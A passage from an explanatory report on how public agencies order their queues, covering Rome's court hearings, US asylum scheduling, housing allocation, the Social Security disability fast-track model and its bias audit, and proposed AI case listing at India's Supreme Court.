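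Bray and colleagues estimate that the change shortened cases by 111 days, or 12%, compared with how long they would have taken if the six judges had followed the trend among the other 44. Cases slowed across the whole court. The average wait for a hearing rose from 333 days to 356 for the six judges and from 264 to 336 in the other sections.

The difference could be luck, because there were only six judges and they had not been chosen at random. To check, the researchers randomly regrouped the judges 10,000 times. In their stricter comparison, fewer than 4% of these groups showed larger improvements both in how often a hearing ended a case and in how long people waited for a hearing. The six judges did not hold hearings more often than the others after the change, so harder work is unlikely to explain the difference.

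The evidence that rulings improved is weaker. The rate of appeals to Italy's supreme court fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the other sections in the simplest comparison, but by only 1.5 points after adjustment for judge, month and type of case. The appeals data also stop thirteen months after the change.

Reordering hearings cannot by itself raise the number of cases a court closes in the long run. Most of the gain in Rome came from having fewer cases open at once. But reordering also slightly reduced the work in each case, because a judge who returns to a case after six weeks instead of nine months has less to reread. A court considering the same change can first count how many of its own first, second and third hearings end the case.

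### Newest first in the US asylum queue

If the single officer takes the newest case first, the average wait stays at nine days, but individual waits vary more. She starts 54% of cases within a day of their arrival, compared with 19% under first come, first served. But nearly 4% of cases wait more than fifty days, compared with 0.6%, because cases she doesn't start quickly have to wait while she handles newer ones.

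US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) uses this rule, newest first, for people already in the country who apply for asylum on their own initiative. According to USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Interview Scheduling*, the agency's predecessor adopted the rule in January 1995, and it lasted until December 2014. The order that replaced it, described in USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Scheduling Bulletin*, put rescheduled interviews first, then children's applications, then all other applications from oldest to newest. USCIS went back to newest first in January 2018.

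Its reason was that the order of the queue affects who applies. An applicant can get permission to work while a claim is pending, so a long wait benefits somebody with a weak claim. If officers interview new applicants within weeks and send the unsuccessful ones to immigration court, a weak claim no longer lets somebody work legally for years. None of the formulas above accounts for this, because they treat the number of arrivals as fixed.

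Taking the newest applications first delays people who are already waiting, including those with strong claims. When the policy returned, Royce Murray of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, objected that brand-new applications would now go ahead of people who had waited months or years (Murray, 2018, *USCIS Changes to Asylum Interview Scheduling Allows Long-Pending Cases to Languish*).

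Figures in USCIS's *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (2026) show what happened to the queue later. The last column follows from the other two:

| Fiscal year | New applications | Pending at year end | Cases leaving the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 249,000 | 569,000 | 92,000 |
| 2023 | 466,000 | 1,013,000 | 23,000 |
| 2024 | 423,000 | 1,342,000 | 94,000 |
| 2025 | 408,000 | 1,434,000 | 316,000 |

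A newest-first rule can deter weak claims only if officers reach new applications quickly. In 2023, about twenty-one people applied for every case that left the queue. Even if officers had worked only on that year's applications, a new applicant would have had roughly a 95% chance of still waiting at the end of the year. The incentive to file a weak claim therefore remained, and older cases waited as well.

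Newest first did not keep the queue under control, but it may still have deterred some people from applying, even though applications rose. USCIS attributes the backlog to high filing volumes and surges in global displacement, and nobody knows how many people would have applied under oldest first.

In March 2024 the Biden administration added a second track, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces last in first out processing for affirmative asylum interviews*. Some officers now start with the oldest applications and work forward, while others continue with the newest. This reserves part of the agency's capacity for people whom a newest-first order would never reach. The 2026 rule still refers to that scheduling page for current priorities.

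The same rule also tries to shrink the queue by letting officers, since July 2026, send some applicants to immigration court without an interview. Up to 445,000 pending cases may qualify because the applicant seems to have missed a one-year filing deadline. Software could find candidates by scanning applications for entry dates, filing dates and security results, and an officer would then review the file. USCIS expects shorter waits for strong claims but accepts that the immigration courts' backlog will grow at first, so part of the reduction in its own queue comes from moving cases to the courts.

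No ordering rule helps while an agency makes no decisions. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Asylum Update* (2025, revised April 2026) notes that USCIS paused asylum decisions indefinitely, then lifted the pause for applicants from countries it did not consider high-risk.

### When more cases arrive than staff can handle

The waiting-time formulas apply only when the load is below 1. Above that, the ordering rule decides who makes up the growing backlog.

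Suppose 110 cases arrive at an office each week, 22 of them urgent, and staff can complete 100. If urgent cases go first, staff complete all 22 and 78 routine cases, 10 fewer than arrive. After a year, 520 routine cases are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven weeks if staff take routine cases in order of arrival. If staff instead took all cases in order of arrival, the backlog would also be 520, but every new case, urgent or routine, would wait over five weeks.

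Within the routine class, it matters a great deal that cases are taken in order of arrival. Everyone waits longer and longer, but each case eventually gets its turn. If software instead gives every case its own score and staff always take the highest, the shortage falls entirely on the ten lowest-scoring cases each week. Those people, one in eleven of all applicants, never get a decision. A finer score makes this indefinite postponement worse, because a difference of a hundredth of a point may determine whether a case is ever decided. Taking the newest case first also leaves some people waiting forever, but they are the ones who, by bad luck, were not reached in their first few days.

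A common remedy is to let priority rise with time waited. Each urgent case might earn 10 points a day and each routine case 1, with staff always taking the case that has the most points. A routine case that has waited thirty days then goes ahead of any urgent case that has waited less than three. For the single officer with a load of 0.9, two formulas give the result, where W is the nine-day wait under first come, first served, r is the ratio of routine to urgent points (0.1) and ρᵣ is the load from routine cases (0.72):

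- Routine wait: W / (1 − ρᵤ × (1 − r))
- Urgent wait: W − ρᵣ × (1 − r) × routine wait

Routine cases wait 10.7 days on average instead of 11.0, and urgent cases 2.0 days instead of 1.1. Harm per case rises from 11.0 units to 12.7, which is still about half of what it was under first come, first served. That increase seems acceptable because the rule ensures that no case is overtaken forever. In an overloaded office, the backlog would still grow, and urgent waits would lengthen at about a tenth of the speed of routine ones.

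A maximum wait is a blunter protection. Once a case has waited for, say, eight weeks, staff must take it next. If the load is comfortably below 1, few cases reach the limit, so enforcing it delays other cases little. The overloaded office can meet the limit for a little over a year, until the backlog exceeds 620 routine cases and a new one would wait longer than eight weeks. After that, to meet the limit, staff must complete all 88 routine cases that reach it each week. This leaves 12 places for 22 urgent cases, so the backlog still grows by 10 cases a week, but the added cases are now urgent.

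An office that announces a maximum wait therefore has to know its load. When arrivals exceed capacity, it can add staff, do less work on each case or receive fewer cases. If it does none of these, it will exceed that maximum or make urgent cases wait.

### Strict ranking or reserved shares

Another way to protect lower-ranked cases is to reserve a share of capacity for each class. In the office with 110 arrivals and 100 places a week, reserving 20 places for urgent cases and 80 for routine ones would spread the shortage in proportion to arrivals. The urgent backlog would grow by 2 cases a week and the routine backlog by 8.

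Rigid shares waste capacity when arrivals are irregular. If the single officer kept one day in five for urgent cases and four for routine ones, and never used a spare day for the other class, urgent cases would wait about 45 days and routine ones about 11. Both waits are longer than the nine days under first come, first served, because she would have nothing to do on some of the reserved days. Staff should be free to give an unused place to another class.

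Moon and Guha model both strict ranking, which fills an agency's places from the top category down, and reserved shares, which divide the places among categories by weight. Under reserved shares, a category with 40% of the total weight gets 40% of the places. Each member's chance of getting a place is the category's number of places divided by its number of members, up to a maximum of 1.

They then ask how two groups of people fare when the groups are spread unevenly across the categories. Suppose 1,000 people need housing, half from the north of a city and half from the south. The top category contains 100 people, 99 from the north and one from the south, and the other 900 are in the lower category. In this table the share system gives each category half of the places:

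| Places | Strict: north housed | Strict: south housed | Strict: north's advantage | Shares: north's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 60% | 50% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 190 | 28% | 10% | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 20% | 0.2% | 99 times | 2.5 times |
| 50 | 10% | 0.1% | 99 times | 2.5 times |

Moon and Guha show that as places become scarce, strict ranking can make a small relative advantage grow without limit, whereas under shares the advantage stays almost constant until a category has all the places it can use. The gap in percentage points can shrink even as the relative advantage grows. When places fall from 100 to 50, the gap between north and south halves from about 20 points to 10, and an official who watched only that figure would think things had improved.

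However, the advantage becomes huge only if one group is nearly absent from the categories that still get places. Once the agency serves only the top category, further cuts don't change the ratio, as in the last two rows. With 99 northerners and one southerner in that category, the ratio stops rising at 99. If the top category had the same mix as the whole population, there would be no disparity.

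Moon and Guha's own example is much milder. They used October 2024 data on people in shelters in a large North American city and ranked families above single adults for permanent housing. With places for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others would get one, making the claimants' chance 26% higher. Giving 70% of places to families and 30% to single adults, a split the researchers chose arbitrarily, would reduce the gap to 13%.

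Reducing disparity increases total harm if the categories reflect real need. Suppose that, in the table's example, going without a place causes ten units of harm to each person in the top category and one unit to anyone else. With 100 places, strict ranking prevents 1,000 units. Equal shares prevent 550, because half of the most vulnerable people go without. The model includes no measure of need, so it can't establish which result is better. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a score recognises urgency less well in one group than in another.

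The model also covers a single round, with fixed weights and no reallocation of places that a category cannot use. At 550 places in the table, the lack of reallocation leaves 175 empty. Real agencies would hand them out, which would help the lower category. In a real queue, people who miss out this month are still waiting next month. If the load is below 1, strict ranking makes them wait longer but serves them eventually. The model most closely resembles a queue in permanent overload, where those at the bottom miss out in every round.

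Reserved shares suit a queue in which everybody is waiting for the same thing. A service that offers several kinds of help can run a separate queue for each. Los Angeles has scored homeless people from 0 to 17 on vulnerability and recommended those with 8 or more for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind. In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) point out that the cutoffs were not based on how many people join the queue and how many homes become available, so more people can qualify for a type of housing than will ever get it.

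The alternative proposed by Tang and colleagues uses past records to estimate how well each new person would do with each kind of help. From each estimate it subtracts an amount that is larger the scarcer that help is, and the person joins the queue for the help that scores highest. Each queue is first come, first served, so later arrivals cannot overtake people already waiting. Tang and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the rate at which people left homelessness by about 5%, or some 500 more people a year. That figure comes from a simulation on historical data and depends on how well the records predict what would have happened to people given a different kind of help.

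## Choosing what the score predicts: the disability fast track

To put urgent cases first, an office has to know which cases are urgent. In a long queue nobody has read most of the files, so software has to estimate something about each case from what the applicant wrote on a form. Designers tend to choose what to predict based on convenience, because a model can learn only from recorded results.

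### Five targets and three claimants

A disability agency could rank claims on at least five grounds: need (how badly off the claimant is now), delay harm, the benefit from prompt service, the chance of approval, and ease of processing (how little work the claim needs). The benefit from prompt service is the loss a fast track would prevent, roughly the delay harm multiplied by the months saved. This benefit can be small even for a desperate claimant if hospitals are slow to send records.

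Carlos, Denise and Ruth are three invented claimants. Carlos has schizophrenia, sleeps in his car and has records at six clinics. Denise has a worsening spinal condition and falls further behind on her rent each month. Ruth has lost her sight, but her husband's salary covers the bills and one eye clinic holds all her records. A fast track would save Carlos one month, Denise four and Ruth five.

| Target | Carlos | Denise | Ruth | Resulting order |
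|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need now (out of 10) | 9 | 6 | 4 | Carlos, Denise, Ruth |
| Delay harm (units a month) | 3 | 4 | 1 | Denise, Carlos, Ruth |
| Benefit from prompt service (units) | 3 | 16 | 5 | Denise, Ruth, Carlos |
| Chance of approval | 70% | 50% | 98% | Ruth, Carlos, Denise |
| Ease (examiner's hours) | 12 | 6 | 2 | Ruth, Denise, Carlos |

Each target gives a different order, and all five could appear in a brochure as "prioritising claims".

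A triage score can legitimately consider how quickly a claim can be handled. The cμ rule divides delay harm by handling time, which gives Denise 0.67 units per hour of work, Ruth 0.5 and Carlos 0.25, so Denise goes first, then Ruth, then Carlos. Ruth goes ahead of Carlos, although each month of delay harms him three times as much, because handling her claim first delays his by only two hours. A score based on handling time alone would put Ruth first.

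An agency's own files record whether an examiner approved a claim and how long the decision took, but not whether the claimant lost her home while waiting. To train a model to predict harm from delay, the agency would have to follow claimants through tax, housing or death records, as Autor and colleagues did with earnings. The benefit from prompt service is even harder to measure, because the agency can't observe the same claimant both fast-tracked and left in the ordinary queue.

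### Likely approval and likely speed

The Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) model predicts the two targets that the US Social Security Administration can most easily learn from its own files. The agency hired the research firm Abt Associates to look for bias in the model, and the resulting audit, *An Investigation on Bias in the Quick Disability Determinations Model* (Prenovitz and colleagues, 2023), also describes how the model works.

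The model scores each new claim on how likely an examiner is to approve it and how likely the decision is to come quickly. The agency combines the two and puts a claim on the fast track if the combined score is high enough. Suppose the agency multiplies the two scores. If Ruth has a 98% chance of approval and a 90% chance of a quick decision, her combined score is 0.88. Denise, at 50% and 40%, gets 0.20. Carlos is more likely than Denise to be approved, but his scattered records give him only a 10% chance of a quick decision, so he gets 0.07.

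The model scores four groups of claimants separately, and more than 99% of its inputs are text terms. According to Social Security Administration (2024), an inventory of the agency's AI, the scores are based on application forms from millions of earlier applicants. The model scores a claim from its wording and the results of past claims, before anyone has gathered the medical evidence. If earlier claimants who wrote "metastatic" usually won within weeks, that word raises a new claimant's score.

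Selecting such claims raises throughput, at least in an overloaded office. It also reaches many people in great need, because a claim for advanced cancer is usually easy to approve and the claimant may not have long to live. The overlap between easy approval and great need depends on the illness, though. Severe mental illness can be just as disabling, but the evidence for it is much harder to read off a form. *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), a report from the nonprofit National Academy of Social Insurance, cites medical experts' warning that developers have built fewer AI tools for mental health claims because these claims are so complex.

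Past approvals are also an imperfect record of who qualifies. The academy's task force estimates that 48% of appealed initial refusals end in an award. Some of those claimants grew sicker or found better evidence during the appeal, so the first examiner was not always wrong. But a model trained on first decisions treats all of their claims as failures, so it will give low scores to new claimants who describe themselves in similar words.

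### What the 2023 audit found

Prenovitz and colleagues examined 5.5 million claims, of which examiners had quickly allowed 557,353, or about one in ten. The agency has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades, so they used outside data as well as the agency's records. The model identified Black applicants' claims for the fast track at a rate 9 to 13 percentage points lower than White applicants' claims.

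Many of the claims the model finds involve cancer. People with cancer made up 5% of applicants but 38% of quick allowances. If both shares refer to the same 5.5 million claims, examiners quickly allowed roughly three-quarters of the cancer claims and about one in fifteen of the others.

A concentration like that can produce a racial gap even if the model treats everyone with the same illness alike. Suppose that, among claims examiners could allow quickly, it flags 80% of those for cancer and 30% of the rest, whatever the claimant's race. If cancer accounts for 45% of these claims in one racial group and 25% in another, the model flags 52.5% of them in the first group and 42.5% in the second. These figures are invented, but the ten-point gap is about the size of the one in the audit.

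This would explain the gap but not justify it. The second group's claims were just as ready for a quick approval, yet more of them waited in the ordinary queue. Whether that is unfair depends on how the agency defines fair waiting.

The model also gives misspelled words different weights from the correct spellings. A claimant who types "lukemia" may therefore get a different score from one with the same disease who types "leukemia". People with little schooling, or who are writing in a second language, probably make more of these mistakes. The agency could correct spelling before it scores a claim, which would be inexpensive and would not change the legal test.

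The auditors cautioned that they could not say whether the bias arose inside the model. However, the Social Security Administration's own summary, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*, says Abt concluded that the fast-track process is not the source of the differences, because it begins with the claimant's completed application. The National Academy of Social Insurance considers the audit "not definitive" about bias, but sees it as evidence that the fast track under-represents Black and Hispanic people.

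The academy's reading is better. An unequal result can come from the words in the application, from applicants' unequal medical care before they applied, from the weights the model gives to words (including misspellings), or from the agency's choice of what the model should predict. Starting the analysis at the completed form doesn't rule out the last two.

Researchers had already shown how much the choice of target can matter. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with the greatest health needs. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care instead of their health needs. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access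 to care. The software therefore ranked them as healthier than they were, and fewer of them got the extra help.

The cost predictions in that case could be accurate for both groups, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with how ill the patients actually were. The disability model needs a similar check. An auditor could have clinicians and caseworkers rate the need of a sample of claimants without seeing the scores, then count how many of the neediest the fast track missed. The comparison with the health programme is imperfect, because the Social Security Administration describes its model as a way to find likely, well-documented approvals, not as a measure of need.

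The agency's summary mentions that Abt presented options for addressing the differences, but it doesn't mention any change to the model in response. According to the inventory, the agency "routinely refines" the model to reflect recent applicants. Such updates can keep up with new drug names and new ways of describing an illness, but they don't change what the model predicts, so a model refitted to the latest quick approvals will still favour the kinds of claim that examiners approve quickly.

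### A list of diagnoses instead of a score

Compassionate Allowances, the agency's other fast track, works from a set list of grave conditions. The Social Security Administration announced the latest additions in August (*Social Security Adds 14 Conditions to Compassionate Allowances List*, 2026).

A list is easy to inspect. CBS News invited readers to see the new conditions in *Social Security adds 14 health conditions to fast-track disability list*, and a patient group whose disease is missing knows what to ask for. Printing thousands of word weights in a newspaper would not have the same effect. The list also treats two people with the same listed disease alike, provided the software recognises the name, even if one has records at a single hospital and the other at six clinics. As a prediction target, the list is closer to the severity of the illness than to the ease of the paperwork.

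The weakness of a list is that the claimant needs a diagnosis. An uninsured man may have a listed cancer that no doctor has diagnosed. The National Academy of Social Insurance points out that some applicants have very little medical evidence because they lack insurance, live far from a hospital or have been homeless. A list also doesn't help someone with four moderate illnesses that together make work impossible. A statistical model could in principle detect such a combination from the words on the form, if past claimants who described it had usually been approved quickly.

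Neither fast track measures how much harm waiting would do. A man with a listed disease, a pension and a paid-off house goes ahead of Denise, who may be evicted. The agency's "dire need" flag helps only people who are appealing a refusal. To take hardship into account before the first decision, the agency could add two or three questions about rent, food and medicine to the application and use the answers to help order the queue. It would have to verify some of the answers, since applicants would have a reason to exaggerate.

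### AI on disability claims in 2025 and 2026

The National Academy of Social Insurance lists a second model that orders claims, this one at the hearing stage. PATH uses machine learning to identify cases that are likely to win at a hearing and refers them to judges or senior adjudicators for priority review. Like the first model, it predicts the chance of approval. That choice is easier to defend at the hearing stage, because the agency has already refused these claimants at least once, and those who deserve benefits have been waiting since they were first wrongly refused. But PATH still doesn't prioritize claimants whose cases are close, however much waiting harms them.

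Other tools help staff decide claims. IMAGEN, which some state examiners use, searches and organises medical records, which can exceed a thousand pages for one claimant. Insight checks draft hearing decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems, is putting $1.98 million into IMAGEN and the examiners' case-processing system, starting in October 2024. The fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* forecasts that the work could save thousands of hours a year. That would be a small saving for an agency that handles over two million claims a year, since three thousand hours would come to about five seconds a claim.

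The academy's task force recommends a more ambitious target for this kind of software. The agency would look for claims with a high probability of eventual approval, including some that an examiner would now refuse but could approve at once with a closer look or one more medical record. A model with that target would learn from the final result after appeals. It would still miss people who qualified but gave up after the first refusal, because their files also end with a refusal.

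The task force also warns that if such software highlights only evidence in the claimant's favour, an examiner who sees nothing highlighted may conclude that the claim is weak. Nobody knows how many refusals happen this way. A fast-track flag could have the same effect. The rules let the flag affect only timing, but an examiner who has learned that flagged claims are usually good may come to expect unflagged claims to be weaker.

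Electronic record sharing is also changing which claims are easy to decide. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) reports that a health-data network now lets the agency retrieve complete, structured records within seconds or minutes. This could greatly help somebody like Carlos if all six of his clinics join the network. If they don't, his claim will look even slower beside claims that rely on records from large hospitals that have joined. A model trained on recent decision times would then partly rank claimants by their clinics' computer systems.

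The text the models depend on is also changing. In April 2026 the agency sponsored a workshop on how doctors' use of AI affects medical records and the decisions based on them. The National Academies (2026) agenda includes a session on examiners' experience with such records. Claimants can also have a chatbot fill in their forms. This will improve their spelling, which removes one source of unequal scores, but the word weights the agency derived from people's own descriptions may work poorly on descriptions written by a chatbot.

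The agency has adopted new terms for its AI faster than it has published details about it. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* applies the term "super intelligence" to all the agency's AI and dates the agency's use of AI back more than twenty years, so the term must cover statistical models far simpler than a current chatbot. In August 2026 the agency asked outsiders for advice on a new strategy, including the use of agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) covers five topics: finding uses for AI, recruiting staff, technical architecture, training and governance. The topics do not include which outcome a triage score should predict, though a respondent could raise this under governance.

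### Do easy claims free staff for hard ones?

There is a good case for taking easy claims first even if they are not the neediest. Suppose ten claims in every hundred need two hours each and the other ninety need eight. The easy ones take up 20 of the 740 hours of work, or under 3%. The other claimants then wait about 3% longer than they would if staff took everything in order of arrival, according to the formula for a queue in which one class always goes first. That adds about six days to a 200-day wait. In exchange, a tenth of all claimants, many of whom have cancer, get a decision within days or weeks.

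Other claims wait longer as the fast track grows. If half of all claims needed only two hours of work each and went first, they would take up a fifth of the work, and the rest would wait about 25% longer, or 250 days instead of 200. An agency that uses better software to widen its fast track should therefore not assume that the added delay will stay as small as it was before.

The National Academy of Social Insurance argues that speeding up one person's claim does not necessarily hurt anybody else, because everyone who meets the legal test is entitled to benefits. One person's award does not prevent another's, but a fast track still makes the claimants who are overtaken wait longer unless it saves work. If Ruth's claim takes an examiner two hours whether it is opened in the first week or the seventh month, moving it ahead of Carlos's saves no time and makes him wait two hours longer.

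The fast track may well save work. Medical records go out of date, so an examiner who opens a claim after seven months may have to order new ones, and claimants who have heard nothing call to ask why. If a quick claim takes two hours on the fast track instead of three in the ordinary queue, ten such claims save ten hours, enough to decide one more hard claim. The academy's task force wants the agency to use the time saved on claims with little evidence and on complex ones, such as behavioural health claims. It adds the condition that the agency at least maintain its staffing resources. If managers cut posts to match the hours saved, people with hard claims gain nothing from the fast track.

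Agency-wide totals cannot show whether any of this happens, because other changes could also have raised them. The agency processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that examiners complete 13% more cases a week. It also credits a separate measure, Disability Examiner Decisional Authority, with more than 150,000 expedited cases since 2025, and the arrival of electronic records may have helped too.

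The agency could test whether the fast track saves work by comparing claims that scored just above the cutoff with claims that scored just below it. The two groups are nearly identical on everything the model uses, so a difference in examiners' hours per claim would be due mostly to the fast track. Staff would need to record the hours spent on each claim as well as the dates.

The comparison would not measure the effect on everybody else in the queue. To measure that, the agency would need to vary the size of the fast track between state agencies. It could lower the cutoff for a year in a randomly chosen half of them. If fast-tracking easy claims frees staff for hard ones, then claims for mental illness and claims with records at many clinics should move faster in the state agencies that fast-track more. If those claims slow down, the fast track is taking staff time from them.

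An examiner can clear a hard claim quickly by refusing it, so the agency should check how many refusals in each group of offices end in an award on appeal, as well as speed. With more time to collect missing evidence, examiners should make fewer refusals that a judge later reverses.

Software could also help direct the saved hours. The academy's task force suggests training it to recognise claims with too little evidence and to propose what information would complete them. With that target, Carlos's claim would come first, and the alert on the examiner's screen would list the clinics to write to.

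## Deciding what software may rank: court listing in India

Unlike a benefits agency, a court has to decide whether software should rank its cases at all before it asks what a score should predict, because a prisoner or a tenant may lose as much from a late hearing as from a bad ruling. India's Supreme Court, which has more than 90,000 cases waiting, spent much of 2026 on that decision and has not finished.

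### How a case gets a hearing date

Every case starts at the registry, the court's administrative office. Staff give it a number, check the papers for defects and send them back to the lawyer if they find any. When the lawyer returns the corrected papers, staff register the case and verify the corrections. Raghav Gupta, a Delhi advocate, said in Supreme Court Observer's *The Listing Game* that the first check usually takes two or three days and that lawyers then get 28 days to make corrections.

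A verified case can go on the cause list, which shows what each bench, or panel of judges, will hear that day. A registrar prepares the list from the roster, under the Chief Justice's directions. Lawyers who work in the court disagree about how much of this the Chief Justice does himself. In 2024 one described a daily discussion between the Chief Justice and three registrars, while two others called the process automatic.

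The listing date of a new case depends mostly on the calendar. "Listing is automatic", the Supreme Court of India (2026) told lawyers at the head of a cause list for 9 March. SCC Online's *Automatic listing of urgent cases* (2025) describes a circular that took effect on 1 December 2025. The circular kept the existing timetable for ordinary cases. The registry lists those verified on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday for the following Monday, and those verified on a Friday, Saturday or Monday for the following Friday. Cases about bail, the death penalty, unlawful detention, eviction or demolition now get a date within two working days, as does any other case where someone needs an urgent temporary order.

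The two days begin only when the registry has verified the case. If staff take three days to find a defect in a bail application, the lawyer takes one day to correct it and staff take four more to verify the correction, the prisoner has waited eight days before the guarantee starts. In 2024 the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers who file cases there, complained on behalf of 137 of them that verifying an urgent case could take days or weeks.

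A separate ranking applies on "miscellaneous days", when judges hear new cases and shorter applications. SCC Online's *Supreme Court circular* lists the sixteen categories used to order them since 29 December 2025. Applications for an early hearing come first, new cases second and bail third. People with disabilities and acid attack victims come seventh, people over 80 eighth and people below the poverty line ninth. Ongoing cases that fit no other category come fifteenth.

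This ordering rule can do harm even though judges wrote it, any lawyer can read it, and it involves no prediction. A litigant who claims priority must produce proof from a government authority, which may be hardest to get for the people the category is meant to help. If benches regularly run out of time before they reach the fifteenth category, its cases risk being postponed indefinitely, as can happen under any strict ranking.

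Full hearings go roughly oldest first. The Supreme Court of India's *Daily Cause List* (2026) for 23 April states that the order follows the date of initial filing, and the first case under that note is an appeal from 2004.

Some cases get lost. Judges order a hearing "after two weeks", and then the case goes into "a bit of a blackhole", as one advocate told Supreme Court Observer. In August 2024 two judges reprimanded the registry for not listing a petition despite a court order. A program that reminded staff of every date the judges had set would prevent much of this without ranking cases.

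### Asking for an earlier date

A lawyer whose client cannot wait may "mention" the case, which means asking for an earlier date. Until late 2025 lawyers did this in open court each morning, and if the Chief Justice agreed, he heard the case or sent it to another bench the next day.

SCC Online's *oral mentioning of matters before CJI* describes the current procedure, in which the lawyer submits a form and a letter explaining why the case cannot wait for its scheduled date. A mentioning officer passes them to the registrar for listing, who asks the Chief Justice for orders. The papers are normally due by 3 p.m. the day before, but if a demolition or an execution is too close for that, the lawyer can hand them in before 10:30 a.m. on the day. Senior counsel, the court's most prominent advocates, may no longer mention cases. Choudhury points out in *Supreme Court announces changes to mentioning,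 urgent listing and adjournment rules* that lawyers with an urgent new case no longer have to compete for a slot.

The letter goes to a person who can weigh facts that no category covers, such as a bulldozer parked outside a house. But clients have an advantage if their lawyers write good letters and know whom to phone when nothing happens. Gupta went further in 2024 and alleged that registry officials and parties sometimes collude, and that "well-connected parties, larger firms and prominent names" often get priority. This is one lawyer's allegation, and his colleague Harshit Anand thought that the registry had seldom missed a date in the previous couple of years, and that the misses were mostly in politically sensitive cases.

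### Tools that read and tools that rank

Most of the Supreme Court's AI helps people read, write or find things. Supreme Court Observer's *The Master and the machine* (2026) describes tools for transcription, translation and research. SCAORA, in comments reported by LiveLaw (2026), lists five kinds of tool that the court has already deployed. The software that would order cases is at a much earlier stage:

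| Tool | Task | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SUVAS | Translates judgments and other documents | In use |
| SUPACE | Helps with legal research | In use |
| Live transcription | Turns oral argument into text | In use |
| SuSahayak | Helps visitors to the court's website | In use |
| AI-assisted e-filing | Helps process new filings | In use |
| Case-status platform | Updates records when another court makes an order | Announced in January |
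| Listing software | Would order cases and assign them to benches | Reported in March, not known to be in use |
| AI for early-hearing applications | Would decide who may move up | One judge's proposal |

*Supreme Court to launch AI-powered digital platform to track case pendency*, by Roy, reports the January announcement. The platform would record each case's current status but not what priority it should have.

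The distinction between reading and ranking matters because ranking mistakes are harder to notice. If a transcription tool gets a lawyer's words wrong, the lawyer can see the error on the page and object. A case that a listing tool ranks too low is missing from that day's list, but so are thousands of correctly ranked cases.

Software that looks for defects in new filings is harder to classify. It reads filings and doesn't rank them, but a case cannot get a date until the registry accepts its papers, so a wrongly flagged defect delays a bail application just as a low rank would. *Beyond Efficiency* (Yogesh D., 2026) warns that automated scrutiny could delay registration in this way. The same article says registry officials still do the checking, so the e-filing tool on SCAORA's list may do something narrower.

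Some lower courts may be further ahead. Chambers, a legal publisher, says the Gujarat High Court uses "predictive docket management". It does not explain what the system predicts, and it says the court's AI policy barely covers criminal cases. If the description is right, software in Gujarat may already affect when people get a hearing, with no national rules in force.

### The March 2026 report and what followed

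In March 2026, *Supreme Court to deploy AI to end human role in case listing*, an article on the legal news site Bar & Bench, reported that AI would take over both listing cases and allocating them to benches. Unnamed "highly placed sources" told the site that Chief Justice Surya Kant had made the decision after an internal inquiry into the registry. The inquiry had found that officials had held the same posts for too long and that outdated technology had helped conceal irregular allocation. The court was also transferring many registry staff.

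The lapse that prompted the inquiry involved a politician, Irfan Solanki, who had challenged an Uttar Pradesh law against gangsters. Three Supreme Court judges had dismissed a nearly identical challenge in December 2022, but the registry put the new one before a fresh bench, and the court learned of the earlier ruling from the state government's lawyers.

To prevent this, the registry needed a search that compares each new petition with those the court has already dismissed. A clerk could check every match in a few minutes. Ranking software would not have prevented it. Moving officials out of posts they have held for years deals with the other problem. The reported failures are a good reason to improve records and rotate staff, but a weaker reason to let a model decide the order of hearings.

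On 14 March, LatestLaws published a different account in *SC develops New Software to assist Case Listing and Bench Allocation* (2026), an item from a syndicated news feed. It said the software would only assist, and the Chief Justice would remain master of the roster. Neither account has much support. *Supreme Court to deploy AI system for case listing, bench allocation* (Goreja, 2026) repeated the first account but credited it to Bar & Bench, so it does not count as confirmation.

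Both could be true of the same program. If software proposes a complete list each evening and the Chief Justice approves it unchanged, he keeps the power to decide the list, but in practice the software draws it up. Whether that counts as assistance depends on how often he changes the list, which neither report mentions.

The court does not seem to have announced that it is running any such software, and later events suggest that people still manage the list. On 28 July the Chief Justice set up a three-judge committee to reform listing, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court forms judges' panel to streamline listing of cases*. A week later a senior advocate, Gaurav Bhatia, complained to him that revised running orders were coming out at 10:29 or 10:30, as the judges sat down, which left lawyers in the wrong courtroom. The Chief Justice asked him to wait for the committee. In late November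 the Supreme Court of India (2026) was still publishing lists of cases for oral mentioning.

The committee's task is modest compared with the March report. It is looking at simplifying the cause list and making benches take cases in the order printed. One of its members, Justice P.S. Narasimha, also chairs the court's AI Committee, so the two efforts may eventually be combined. Making benches follow the printed order first would be sensible, since a computed ranking is of little use if somebody rearranges it just before court opens.

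### One mistake under the draft regulations

The AI Committee published the Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) on 3 June 2026. The rules would cover the Supreme Court, the High Courts, and the courts and tribunals below them. The committee first asked for comments by 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July in the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026).

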